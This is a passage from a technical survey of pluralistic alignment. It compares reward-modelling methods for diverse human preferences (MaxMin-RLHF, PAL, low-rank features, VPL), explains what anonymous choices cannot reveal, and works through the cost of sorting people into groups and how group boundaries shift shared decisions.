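One alternative is a latent class model in which each type has its own reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived an impossibility result for aligning a system to diverse preferences with a single reward model, and proposed learning several at once. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "MaxMin" for the rule they use to combine the groups, which favours whichever is served worst.) If hidden group k makes up a share π<sub>k</sub> of the population, the probability of one person's choices is

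P(choices) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> × P<sub>k</sub>(choice 1) × P<sub>k</sub>(choice 2) × …

where P<sub>k</sub> is the Bradley–Terry probability based on group k's scores.

Because the software isn't told who belongs to which group, it uses expectation-maximization, as latent profile software does. It alternates between estimating each person's membership probabilities and updating the groups, here by retraining their reward models. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) adapted this procedure to DPO, with a separate language model for each hidden type.

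For a new user, the system keeps the reward models fixed and estimates only the probability that the user belongs to each group. Suppose two groups are equally common, and group 1's model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each choice the user makes, while group 2's model assigns 0.4. After one choice, the probability that the user belongs to group 1 is 67%. After five, it is 97%.

From then on, the system treats the user as a typical member of group 1. Further choices will hardly change its predictions, even if they show that the user cares far more about loyalty than the rest of the group. A typology ignores the same kind of difference when it treats Anna's extra 0.8 for loyalty as noise.

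Training several models also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that training many reward models and then running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of compute.

The best argument for grouping people is that individuals rarely provide enough data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers devices such as powered exoskeletons, whose users give a few noisy judgements of "good" or "bad". Grouping similar users reduces the noise. It also limits how many versions of the software a manufacturer has to test, which matters because US regulators require validation of exoskeletons intended for medical use. The manufacturer chooses the number of groups, partly according to how strict the rules are, so the groups have to be useful but don't have to reflect a hidden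 structure in the population.

A common weakness of group models is that a group with only a few members partway through training can fit their quirks too closely. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues' version of expectation-maximization assigns each user to one group but counts the user's judgements slightly towards the others.

Some methods use discrete categories without sorting people into types. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) learns a set of discrete codes for the considerations behind people's choices, and accuracy peaked at around 32 to 64 codes. The system predicts which codes matter from the prompt alone. For example, a question about how to "kill" a computer process calls for less concern about safety than one about how to kill a person, whoever is asking. Two users with opposite values who type the same prompt get the same mixture of codes, so the number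 of codes doesn't measure how many kinds of people there are.

### Blends of prototypes

PAL also learns K typical preference patterns, or prototypes, but it does not assign each person to one of them. Instead, person i has a weight w<sub>ik</sub> for each prototype. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. In one version, a person's score for a response is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores:

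r<sub>i</sub>(x, a) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>ik</sub> × r<sub>k</sub>(x, a)

Another version represents responses as points in a space and assumes that people prefer the responses closest to their own ideal point. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype ideal points.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a brother who has stolen from his employer. In prototype 1, fairness comes first, and in prototype 2, loyalty does. Anna's weights are 0.7 for prototype 1 and 0.3 for prototype 2.

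| Advice | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report him | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| Help him hide it | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Persuade him to own up | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Anna's score for reporting him is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−2.0) = 0.8. Her favourite advice is to persuade him to own up, although neither prototype ranks it first. A model that put her in the group she most resembles would wrongly predict that she prefers reporting him.

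Being 70% prototype 1 is also different from having a 70% chance of belonging to group 1. PAL treats Anna as a blend and predicts a 55% chance that she prefers "persuade him to own up" to "report him". A group model, which assumes she belongs wholly to one of two groups, would predict 47% (0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 95%). The difference grows as Anna makes more choices, because the group model's 70% will move towards 0% or 100%, whereas PAL's can settle at 70%.

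PAL is therefore a hybrid of types and continuous dimensions. Its prototypes look like types, but each person is a weighted mix of them, as in the grade-of-membership models of political opinion. If everyone matched one prototype completely, PAL would reduce to a model of separate groups. Because PAL also allows mixes, finding that three prototypes predict choices well is not evidence that there are three kinds of people. Checking whether most people's weights are close to 0 or 1 would be more informative.

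But the weights depend on where the model places the prototypes. Suppose a researcher moves Anna's two prototypes apart, keeping the midpoint the same, until they differ twice as much on every response. Her weights become 0.6 and 0.4, but every prediction about her stays the same. The data fit both descriptions equally well, although the first makes her look closer to a pure type.

*Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* (Shi, 2026) studies a model with the same structure and gives a condition that removes this ambiguity. If every prototype has at least one person who matches it completely, and no prototype is a blend of the others, only one set of prototypes fits. Shi notes that near-perfect matches or certain other conditions can also be enough. Without a condition of this kind, a statement like "Anna is 70% individualist" has no fixed meaning.

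PAL's training data must show which choices came from the same person, but not anyone's age, country or politics. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only K weights. Before the user has made any choices, a developer can start with the average weights of existing users.

### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues drop the restrictions on the weights. Their model learns K reward features, φ<sub>1</sub> to φ<sub>K</sub>, which measure properties of a response, and gives each person a weight for each one:

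r<sub>i</sub>(x, a) = w<sub>i1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(x, a) + … + w<sub>iK</sub>φ<sub>K</sub>(x, a)

This looks like PAL's formula, but the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Someone who dislikes humour can have a negative weight for it, and the model can also represent someone who cares more about loyalty than PAL's prototypes allow.

The overall size of the weights can also show how consistent a person is. Anna's scores for owning up and reporting differ by only 0.2, so the prototype model predicts that she will waver. If she makes the same choice nearly every time, the features model can multiply all her weights by five. This keeps her preferences in the same order but raises her chance of choosing owning up over reporting from 55% to 73%. A model whose weights must add up to 1 needs a separate setting for consistency.

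The training data must show which choices came from the same rater, but it need not identify anyone. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. Barreto and colleagues say a few examples are enough, because this is an ordinary classification problem with few unknowns. In their experiments with language models, their method's advantage over a reward model that treats everyone alike grew with the number of raters and how much their preferences differed.

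Researchers call such models low-rank because a handful of features can reproduce a huge table with a row of scores for each person. LoRe and reward factorization, two other methods from 2025, build on the same idea. Low-rank models can also fit a population of discrete types, so a good fit is not evidence against types. If a population consisted of K groups, each person's row would match one of K rows, and a model with K features could reproduce the table exactly.

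Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for shared features without knowing who made each choice. For about 550,000 pairs of responses, they subtract a language model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a reward model, and a new user's weight for direction m depends on how badly it predicts that user's choices (its loss, L<sub>m</sub>):

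weight of direction m = e<sup>−L<sub>m</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>−L<sub>j</sub></sup>

These weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the method ends up blending its directions much as PAL blends prototypes.

With a small language model, the best of the top 100 directions was right on 96% of test items about humour, compared with 69% for a single reward model. This exaggerates the gain, because the best direction was chosen using the same items that measured its accuracy. More importantly, the directions show how pairs of responses differ, which need not be how people differ. If everyone prefers clear answers to muddled ones, clarity could be a leading direction even though nobody disagrees about it.

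### A free vector for each person

The most flexible models describe each person with a list of numbers, z<sub>i</sub>, which the reward model takes as an extra input:

r<sub>i</sub>(x, a) = r(x, a, z<sub>i</sub>)

The scores no longer have to be a weighted sum, so the same vector can affect scores in complicated ways that differ between prompts. The best-known example is variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Sriyash Poddar and colleagues in 2024. It computes a new user's vector from several of their labelled choices, using what it learned from earlier users.

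A model that represents each person as a continuous vector can capture distinct groups without assuming they exist. If people came in three types, their vectors could form three tight clusters. But this flexibility makes the numbers in the vectors hard to interpret, and it means the model has to learn how to use them from many people's choices.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with a written description. A language model suggests reasons for a user's choices, keeps the reasoning that helps predict other choices by the same user, and turns it into a persona. The persona can describe someone in far more detail than a group label, and the user can read it. But the personas are only loosely accurate. Another language model judged that 56% of those written by the largest model tested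 strongly matched what the user had said they wanted from a chatbot. When the researchers paired personas with random users, the figure was still 46% to 47%.

### What one choice per person cannot reveal

An ordinary set of anonymous choices doesn't contain enough information to model hidden differences between people. An even split between responses a and b could mean that half of people always prefer a and the other half always prefer b, that everyone's preference shifts from moment to moment, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires an answer.

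Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these explanations, however many people take part. A developer should respond differently to each, by personalizing the system in the first case, averaging out the noise in the second, and asking for more information in the third. Allowing people to answer "neither" shows how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts:

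disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ / 2

Here τ is the variance between people in their average answer, with a counted as +1 and b as −1. If two random people disagree 50% of the time and a person contradicts their own earlier answer 33% of the time, τ is about 0.33. The formula assumes that, given a person's preference, their second answer doesn't depend on their first. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make lasting disagreement look larger than it is.

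Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't distinguish types from a continuum. Two equal groups, one choosing option a 79% of the time and the other 21%, would produce the figures above. So would a population with no groups, in which people's chances of choosing option a are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Asking the same question four times would hardly help, since about 39% of people would give the same answer every time in the first population and 40% in the second. A researcher would need many thousands of people to detect that difference. Asking several different questions about the same value would help more, as in the example with 20 questions about authority.

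Asking people to compare more responses at once can also reveal hidden differences. Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices between two responses are generally not enough to identify these differences, and that developers need people's preferences among at least three. Suppose half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. People would split 50–50 on every pair, just as they would if everyone ranked the responses at random. But nobody in the divided population ranks b first, whereas random rankings would put b first a third of the time.

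These rankings show that people differ, but they don't show that people fall into two types. Suppose one feature equals −1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and people's weights for it follow a bell curve centred on zero. If people always rank by their scores, everyone with a negative weight ranks the responses a, b, c and everyone with a positive weight ranks them c, b, a. There are again only two rankings, even though the weights vary smoothly.

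Anonymous choices are a problem even for a developer who wants one system for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that such a system should aim for the average reward across types of user, but explains that developers cannot learn this average from anonymous choices. Suppose the reward for a is 4 points higher than for b among 30% of people and 1 point lower among the other 70%. On average, the reward for a is 0.5 points higher. But 98% of the first group and 27% of the second choose a, or 48% overall, so a standard reward model scores b higher. The same 48% would appear if everyone had a very slight preference for b. According to the paper, even minimal information about the annotators can improve the result, and full feedback from every type of user allows a developer to learn the best policy.

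Barreto and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. For a fixed number of choices, this bound is smallest when every choice comes from a different rater. New raters make the sample more representative, whereas extra choices from the same few raters can't make up for the people missing from it. But a single choice reveals very little about a rater's personal weights, so a developer who wants to learn how people differ needs many raters and several choices from each.

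### Comparisons on real people

Ryan and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of these methods on real users. They used data from 723 people in PRISM, an international dataset focused on values and controversial topics, and 131 in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They kept only people with at least five choices, and only pairs of responses on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. Each method used some of a test user's choices to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with language models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

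| Method | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL (blend of prototypes) | 56.8 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| VPL (free vector) | 58.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Standard reward model | 61.7 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 68.3 |

On PRISM, the free vector did better with both language models, but only its 4-point lead with the larger model is clearly more than chance. On Chatbot Arena, the prototypes did better, but each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the true order could easily be the reverse. The results weakly support using free vectors to represent disagreements about values. They do not test types against dimensions, because PAL also places people along a continuum and no model in the comparison assigns each person to one group.

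The standard reward model beat both personalized methods, although it treats everyone alike. It had much more training data, because it did not need several choices from each person and could use the unfiltered datasets. For Chatbot Arena, that meant about 23,000 comparisons, while the personalized methods had only 23 training users. The result suggests that a developer with limited data may gain more from learning what makes a response good for most people than from modelling individuals. Because the methods had such different amounts of data, it doesn't show that people's preferences hardly differ. Adding personas to the standard model made no clear difference to its accuracy.

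People's earlier choices predicted their preferences better than their demographics did. On PRISM, an AI judge using the largest language model was right 53.9% of the time when given a user's demographics and 57.8% when given examples of the user's earlier choices. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice. This fits the finding that a person's country poorly predicts their values.

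Shi's study bears more directly on whether people form groups. It fitted four prototypes to 4,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. People were spread widely between the prototypes, and Shi concluded that mixtures of tastes describe them better than four separate clusters. In data from an election for president of the American Psychological Association, by contrast, voters' weights concentrated towards one of three prototypes. How much people cluster may therefore depend on the subject.

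The sushi result is suggestive, but each person gave only one ranking. Their weights are therefore uncertain, and that uncertainty could make tight clusters look like a continuous spread. Shi's model also reproduced the popularity of each kind of sushi and the order of each pair more accurately than two general-purpose models did. Neither was a plain group model, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have done as well.

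### Why simulated users can favour groups

Many of the other tests use simulated people, so the design of the simulation can determine whether the results favor types or dimensions. Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots and found that it identified groups of users with similar preferences more accurately than rival methods. With sparse and noisy feedback, it also outperformed methods that learn a separate reward model for each user.

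If simulated users come from a few groups whose members have identical preferences, pooling data within each group is bound to help. Suppose 100 users make ten choices each and fall into four equal groups. A group model that sorts them correctly can train each reward model on 250 choices, compared with ten for a model of one individual, and it loses no information because members of a group don't differ. If real users differ within groups, pooling would lose some information about their preferences, and the simulation cannot show how much.

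Prototype models can also have an advantage when the simulated users resemble prototypes. Chen and colleagues tested PAL partly on artificial users based on a set of personas. In Shi's simulations, 60% of the artificial users were nearly pure examples of one prototype, with an average weight of about 96%, which makes the prototypes much easier to find. Simulated users whose weights vary smoothly would instead favour a model with shared features. A developer who relies on simulations should therefore test both kinds of users and check whether the group model still performs better when the users don't form groups.

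## How much is lost when people are sorted into a few groups

A group model describes everyone in a group the same way, which loses no information if they are alike. If people vary continuously, the model replaces each person's position with their group's average, and simple mathematics is enough to calculate the loss. The loss is modest when people differ along one dimension but grows quickly when they differ along several.

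### Cutting one dimension into groups

Suppose loyalty scores follow a bell curve with an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and a researcher divides people at the average. The upper half averages 4.04 and the lower half 2.76. If each person is then given their group's average, Anna, who scored 3.8, counts as 4.04, and so does someone who scored 5.4. Her neighbour, who scored 3.3, counts as 2.76. The grouping erases the 1.6-point difference between Anna and the person who scored 5.4, and increases the 0.5-point difference between Anna and her neighbour to 1.28.

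To measure the overall loss, take the average squared difference between people's scores and their group averages, and divide it by the variance of the scores. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, found the groupings that make this loss as small as possible. He was working on electrical signals that a device has to round to a few levels, but the problem is the same. In the best grouping, each boundary lies halfway between the averages of the groups on either side. For a bell curve, this gives:

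| Number of groups | Share of people in each group | Variance lost | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 36% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 19% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 12% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4%, 11%, 16%, 19%, 19%, 16%, 11%, 4% | 3.5% | 0.19 |

Flierl's *Quantization* approximates the loss from sorting people into K groups as 2.72 / K² when K is large, so doubling the number of groups cuts the loss to about a quarter. If people differed in only one way, a developer could sort them into eight groups and lose little.

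Noisy measurements can make groups look better than they are. Suppose a population contains no types, and half the variance in measured loyalty is noise. If we use each person's score as the estimate of their true loyalty, the average squared error equals the variance of true loyalty, which is no better than guessing the average for everyone. If we instead sort people into eight groups by score and predict each group's average true loyalty, the error is only 52% of that variance. But moving each person's score halfway towards the overall average does slightly better, at 50%, without any groups. A fair test of grouping should compare it with individual scores adjusted in this way.

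### What splitting a scale does to research findings

Psychologists have long divided people into "high" and "low" scorers at the median. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) examined 958 articles from three psychology journals and found that 110 split at least one scale in two, and only 22 of those gave a reason.

If two measures follow bell curves, splitting one at its median multiplies their correlation by 0.798, so a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32. Their shared variance falls to 64% of its original value, matching the 36% loss for two groups. The split weakens a test for any correlation about as much as discarding 36% of the sample, for example by cutting 50 people to 32. Uneven splits lose more. By the same formula, separating the top 10% from everyone else keeps only 34% of the shared variance.

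Splitting can also create false findings. In one of MacCallum and colleagues' examples, two predictors correlate at 0.50, but only the first helps predict the outcome when both are in the analysis. After a median split of both predictors, the second also appears to have a significant effect. The same could happen with moral foundations. Suppose authority and loyalty are correlated, but only authority helps predict people's views on policing. Sorting people into high and low on each would leave differences in authority within the groups, and loyalty would seem to matter because it is correlated with those differences.

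Splitting a continuous measure into two groups often raises its correlation with another measure by chance, though some researchers cite the increase to defend the split. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 people from a population where two continuous measures correlated at 0.30. A median split raised the correlation in 24% of the samples. A developer who finds in a small test that groups predict better than scores should repeat the test on new people before concluding that the groups are real.

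MacCallum and colleagues accept that splitting people into groups makes sense if the differences it discards are only error, but they insist that researchers first test whether distinct groups exist.

### Why several dimensions cost more

Eight groups are plenty for one dimension but not for five. Suppose people vary on d independent dimensions, all bell-shaped and equally variable. However cleverly a researcher draws the boundaries, K groups leave at least this share of the variance unexplained:

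minimum share lost = K<sup>−2/d</sup>

The limit comes from information theory. A label for one of K groups carries at most log₂ K bits. Describing a person's d scores with only a share D of their variance left unexplained takes at least (d / 2) × log₂(1 / D) bits. Setting the two equal and solving for D gives the formula D = K^(−2/d).

| Independent dimensions | Minimum lost with 2 groups | With 4 groups | With 8 groups | Fewest groups that could bring the loss down to 10% |
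|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 10 |
| 3 | 63% | 40% | 25% | 32 |
| 5 | 76% | 57% | 44% | 317 |
| 10 | 87% | 76% | 66% | 100,000 |

If the five moral foundations were independent, a typology with eight groups would lose at least 44% of the variance. The typical error on each foundation would be at least 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 1 for guessing that everybody is average. Doubling the number of groups would lower the minimum share of variance lost by only about a quarter, much less than in one dimension.

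Real groupings lose more than the formula gives. Cutting three of the five dimensions in half and ignoring the other two makes eight groups and loses 62%, so the best possible set of eight groups loses between 44% and 62%. Cutting every dimension into five parts would bring the loss below 10%, but it would make 3,125 groups.

Correlations between the foundations reduce the loss, because a person's score on one helps predict their scores on the others. Using the correlations from the Canadian study of moral profiles and assuming bell-shaped scores, the minimum loss for eight groups falls from 44% to about 31%. A researcher could get close to that, at about 38%, by dividing the strongest shared direction into four ranges and the next strongest into two. Some of what is lost would be measurement error, which isn't worth keeping, but probably not all of it.

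Researchers often choose the number of groups in a typology for reasons that have little to do with how much information is lost. Schmidt and colleagues settled on eight value clusters partly because more clusters did not predict attitudes much better, which at least tests what the groups leave out. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which groups annotators (the people who label training data), sets the number of groups equal to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item. If that number were three, the three groups would lose at least 64% of the variance among people who differed on five independent dimensions. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), which also groups annotators, suggests reading summaries of the groups and choosing a number that gives distinct, interpretable ones. That makes the groups easier to explain, but a clear summary can still describe a group's members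 poorly.

### An experiment with value profiles

How much is lost by grouping people depends on how they differ. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, for people who rate text or answer survey questions. They gave a language model some of a person's ratings and had it write a value profile, a short list of values and beliefs that might explain those ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. They then trained a second model, the decoder, to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. They used half the raters for training and the other half for testing, and repeated this with five random splits.

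To form groups, the algorithm starts with 100 randomly chosen profiles and uses the decoder to calculate how well each one predicts every training rater's answers. For two groups, it searches for the two profiles that give the best predictions when each rater is assigned the one that fits them better. It replaces one profile at a time until no replacement improves the predictions. A new rater joins the group whose profile best predicts their earlier ratings. Raters need not have judged the same items, because the decoder can apply any profile to any item.

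The researchers measured each prediction by its loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person actually chose. The usable information in a description of a rater is the amount by which it reduces the average loss. On OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, the average loss was 0.987 when the decoder knew nothing about the person and 0.829 when it saw up to 32 of their earlier answers, so those answers contained 0.158 units of usable information. Sorting people into two groups reduced the loss by 0.088, to 0.899, and so kept 56% of that information. (The paper's main text gives 51%, but its detailed results give 56%.) The typical probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer was 37% with no information, 41% with two groups and 44% with the earlier answers.

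The table covers the four larger datasets. In DICES, 160 people rated whether conversations were toxic, and the hate speech data come from 864 people. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the usable information in a rater's earlier answers.

| Dataset | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Individual profile | Best single demographic question | All demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60 | 88 | 93 | 71 | 2 | 2 |
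| OpinionQA | 56 | 69 | 77 | 74 | 58 | 81 |
| Hate speech | −5 | 37 | 46 | 76 | 13 | 4 |
| ValuePrism | 0 | 20 | 23 | 94 | – | – |

A negative figure means the groups made predictions slightly worse. Two smaller datasets gave results too noisy to use. In one, sorting people into two groups apparently kept 131% of the information, while sorting them into eight kept 5%.

ValuePrism provides little evidence about people, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each of its roughly 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate rater. The low figures show, as expected, that thousands of different values do not fit into eight groups.

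The hate speech result is better evidence that people can differ in ways that a few groups miss, but the groups used may not have suited the data. The paper's appendix lists the same two-group and four-group profiles for DICES, the hate speech data and a survey of British political opinions. These profiles are mostly about offensive language, so they make little sense for political opinions. This may just be a copying error, but if the algorithm used these profiles for all three datasets, the hate speech figures could understate what better groups would achieve.

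### Groups compared with demographics

In DICES and the hate speech data, demographics were almost useless for predicting people's ratings. The most useful single question was the person's country in DICES and the importance of religion in the hate speech data. Sorting people into two groups worked much better than using country, and sorting them into four groups worked better than using religion. The four DICES groups also cut across every demographic category in the data, so a developer who balanced raters by age, race and gender could still recruit too many people who tolerate insults.

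Politics was the exception. On OpinionQA, a question about political ideology did about as well as sorting people into two groups with the algorithm, and all the demographic questions together did better than sorting them into eight. The algorithm wasn't given people's ideology, but its groups largely matched it, with one consisting almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals.

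The comparison favours the groups because the algorithm assigns people to them using their earlier answers to similar questions, which demographic data don't include. A few ratings can predict people's answers better than demographics can, but that doesn't show that people naturally fall into these groups.

### Do raters fall into a few modes?

In DICES and OpinionQA, two groups kept more than half the information, and eight groups roughly matched individual profiles. On this basis, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that perhaps most raters in these datasets fall into one of very few "modes" of agreement. They add that it is hard to tell whether weaker results on the other datasets reflect real differences or a failure to find the right groups.

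But a continuum would also produce good results from a few groups. If people differ on one bell-shaped dimension, the best two, four and eight groups keep 64%, 88% and 97% of the variance, compared with 60%, 88% and 93% in DICES. The group profiles also suggest a continuum. The two-group solution mainly separates people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it, which sounds like a single scale of sensitivity divided in two.

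Variance measures errors in a person's position on the scale, while usable information measures how much better a model predicts their answers. The two sets of figures are similar in the earlier example with 20 questions about authority, but that is partly luck. If people in that example vary along one dimension, two groups keep about 68% of the usable information about a person's next answer, and four keep about 90%. A model that keeps 60% of the information with two groups is therefore not evidence that people fall into types.

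How the share of information kept rises as groups are added is more informative. If DICES raters came in two types with no differences inside them, two groups would keep nearly all the information. Instead, the share rose from 60% to 88% when the number of groups doubled. Four or more types could explain this, but so could one dimension. On OpinionQA, the share rose more slowly, from 56% to 69% and then 77%. One strong left–right dimension with several weaker ones would produce that pattern, and so would two political camps whose members disagree among themselves. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes the groups as a way to analyse the "dimensionality" of differences between raters, which is a safer interpretation than using them to count distinct types.

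The match between eight groups and individual profiles is weaker evidence than it seems, because individual profiles are an imperfect standard. On DICES, eight groups kept 93% of the information, while people's own profiles kept 71%. The algorithm tries every group profile against a rater's actual answers and keeps the best, whereas an individual profile depends on one attempt by a language model to summarize those answers. When smaller language models wrote the DICES profiles, predictions were worse than with no information.

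A better standard is the person's own earlier answers. If the groups were types with no variation inside them, these answers would add nothing once the decoder knew a person's group. On OpinionQA, the earlier answers contained 0.158 units of information, compared with 0.121 for eight groups, so people in the same group still seem to differ in predictable ways. The practical difference was small: the decoder was right 62.3% of the time using earlier answers and 60.8% using eight groups. On DICES, the gap in information was only 0.007 units, within the margin of error. Eight types could explain so small a gap, but dividing a single dimension into eight slices would leave a gap of about the same size. Here too, comparing the results with those for simulated raters spread along a continuum would help to tell the two explanations apart.

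## Where the choice changes what an AI system does

Sorting people into a few groups can discard much of what distinguishes them, but an AI system doesn't always need that information. Whether it does depends on which of the three aims of pluralistic alignment the developer is pursuing and whether the same decision applies to all users.

### What each aim requires

To cover the range of reasonable views, a system needs a list of positions on an issue. Those positions can be discrete even if people's outlooks vary continuously. For example, residents' sympathy for drivers may vary smoothly, but a city council usually considers only a few plans for car-free streets, and a system can describe each one. Getting the list right is harder. Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents can't choose a view that nobody offered them, so even a very diverse sample will miss positions if the researchers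 wrote too few answers.

A developer can also give each user several answers to choose from, which avoids classifying anyone. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare a system that offers k answers with any rival that offers one. They prove that the system can guarantee at least a k / (k + 1) chance that a random user likes one of its answers at least as much as the rival's. The guarantee is 50% with one answer, 75% with three and 90% with nine, and no method can guarantee more in general.

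Some standard training methods remove the benefit of showing users several answers. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A model trained to win as many comparisons as possible learns to give A every time, so if it gives three answers, all three are A, and 40% of users never see the one they prefer. A model that gave each answer half the time would include a user's preferred answer in 87.5% of sets of three.

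People can request a perspective from an AI system by giving it either a group label or a setting on a dimension. Labels are easier to check, because a developer can compare the system's answers with those of real group members. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far the system's answers are from the group's, both with and without the label. Suppose 70% of a group support a law, and a model gives the supportive answer 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member. The label moves the model's answers in the right direction but increases its error from 20 percentage points to 25.

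A setting such as "loyalty 3.8" is harder to check because few people match a full set of scores. Dividing each of the five moral foundations into only five bands gives 3,125 combinations, so a survey of 1,000 people would leave at least two-thirds of them empty. The developer would instead have to give the system one person's scores at a time and test how well it predicts that person's other answers.

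Matching the frequencies of answers to a single question requires only the percentages, whether they come from types or dimensions. The choice matters when a developer simulates people who answer several questions. In the earlier example with 20 questions about authority, a developer who wrongly assumed two types would simulate a town where 3% of people are near the middle, instead of 22%.

### How group boundaries move a shared decision

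Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Suppose a developer must choose how strictly a forum's AI moderator removes insults, on a scale from 0 to 1, and users' preferred settings are spread evenly along the scale. If the developer splits users into two groups at the midpoint, the groups' average preferences are 0.25 and 0.75, and the average of those is 0.5.

Now the developer splits the lower half in two. The three groups average 0.125, 0.375 and 0.75. If each group counts equally, the setting falls to 0.42, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

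Protecting the worst-off group doesn't solve the problem. If a group's preferences have average m and variance v, their mean squared distance from a setting p is (p − m)² + v. With two halves, the setting that makes the larger of the two distances as small as possible is 0.5. With three groups, the best setting is the one that leaves the lowest group and the upper half equally badly off:

(p − 0.125)² + 0.0052 = (p − 0.75)² + 0.0208

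This gives p = 0.45. The table shows what happens as the developer divides the lower half into more groups and keeps the upper half as one.

| Groups in the lower half | Each group weighted by its size | Each group weighted equally | Worst-off group protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Protecting the worst-off group limits the effect, since the setting never falls below 0.39 however many groups there are. Weighting groups by size removes the effect, but it also gives small minorities very little influence, and developers often use groups to prevent that. Treating every person as a separate group and protecting the worst-off person also gives 0.5. That rule needs no group boundaries, but it depends entirely on the two most extreme people, who may have misread the question.

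If users came in distinct types, a developer could defend the boundaries between groups as a fact about the population, but on a continuum someone has to choose them, and whoever does has some control over the result. A faction could gain influence by presenting itself as three communities. With worst-group methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, the result may depend on how many hidden groups the developer told the software to find.

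The worst-off people can also change once a system starts helping them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) tests ways of deciding whose preferences to collect more of. In one test, the researchers gave priority to the 10% of personas whose preferences a model seemed to predict worst at the start. Predictions for that fixed group improved by 3.3% to 3.8%. But when the researchers ranked everyone again at the end, predictions for the new worst-off group were 0.2% to 0.6% worse than under equal treatment. Protecting a fixed group is therefore different from protecting whoever is worst off at the time.

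### Duplicated options

Reward models have a similar weakness when their training data contain near-copies of the same response. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, explain that standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. In effect, the model ranks responses by how often they beat the others, so the ranking depends on which other responses are in the data.

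Suppose residents compare three plans for car-free streets: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and the current arrangement. Broad expansion beats each of the other two 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Expansion with exemptions wins 40% of the time against broad expansion and 75% against the current arrangement, so it averages 57.5%. Someone then adds a reworded copy of the current arrangement. Broad expansion still averages 60%, but expansion with exemptions rises to 63% and takes first place, although no resident has changed their mind.

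Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of an option can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. Their alternative gives less weight to options that closely resemble others. In the example, giving the two versions of the current arrangement half weight each puts broad expansion back in first place. The proof covers only duplicated options, but a developer could apply the same idea to groups of people, so that splitting a group would also split its influence.

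### Guarantees for every named group

Conflicts between groups are less severe when a system can give different users different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this flexibility to provide a guarantee for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. For example, a user might be both religious and under 30. Ten such labels allow up to 1,024 combinations, and training a separate system for each would leave very little data for most of them. Their method instead learns one policy from a single comparison per user.

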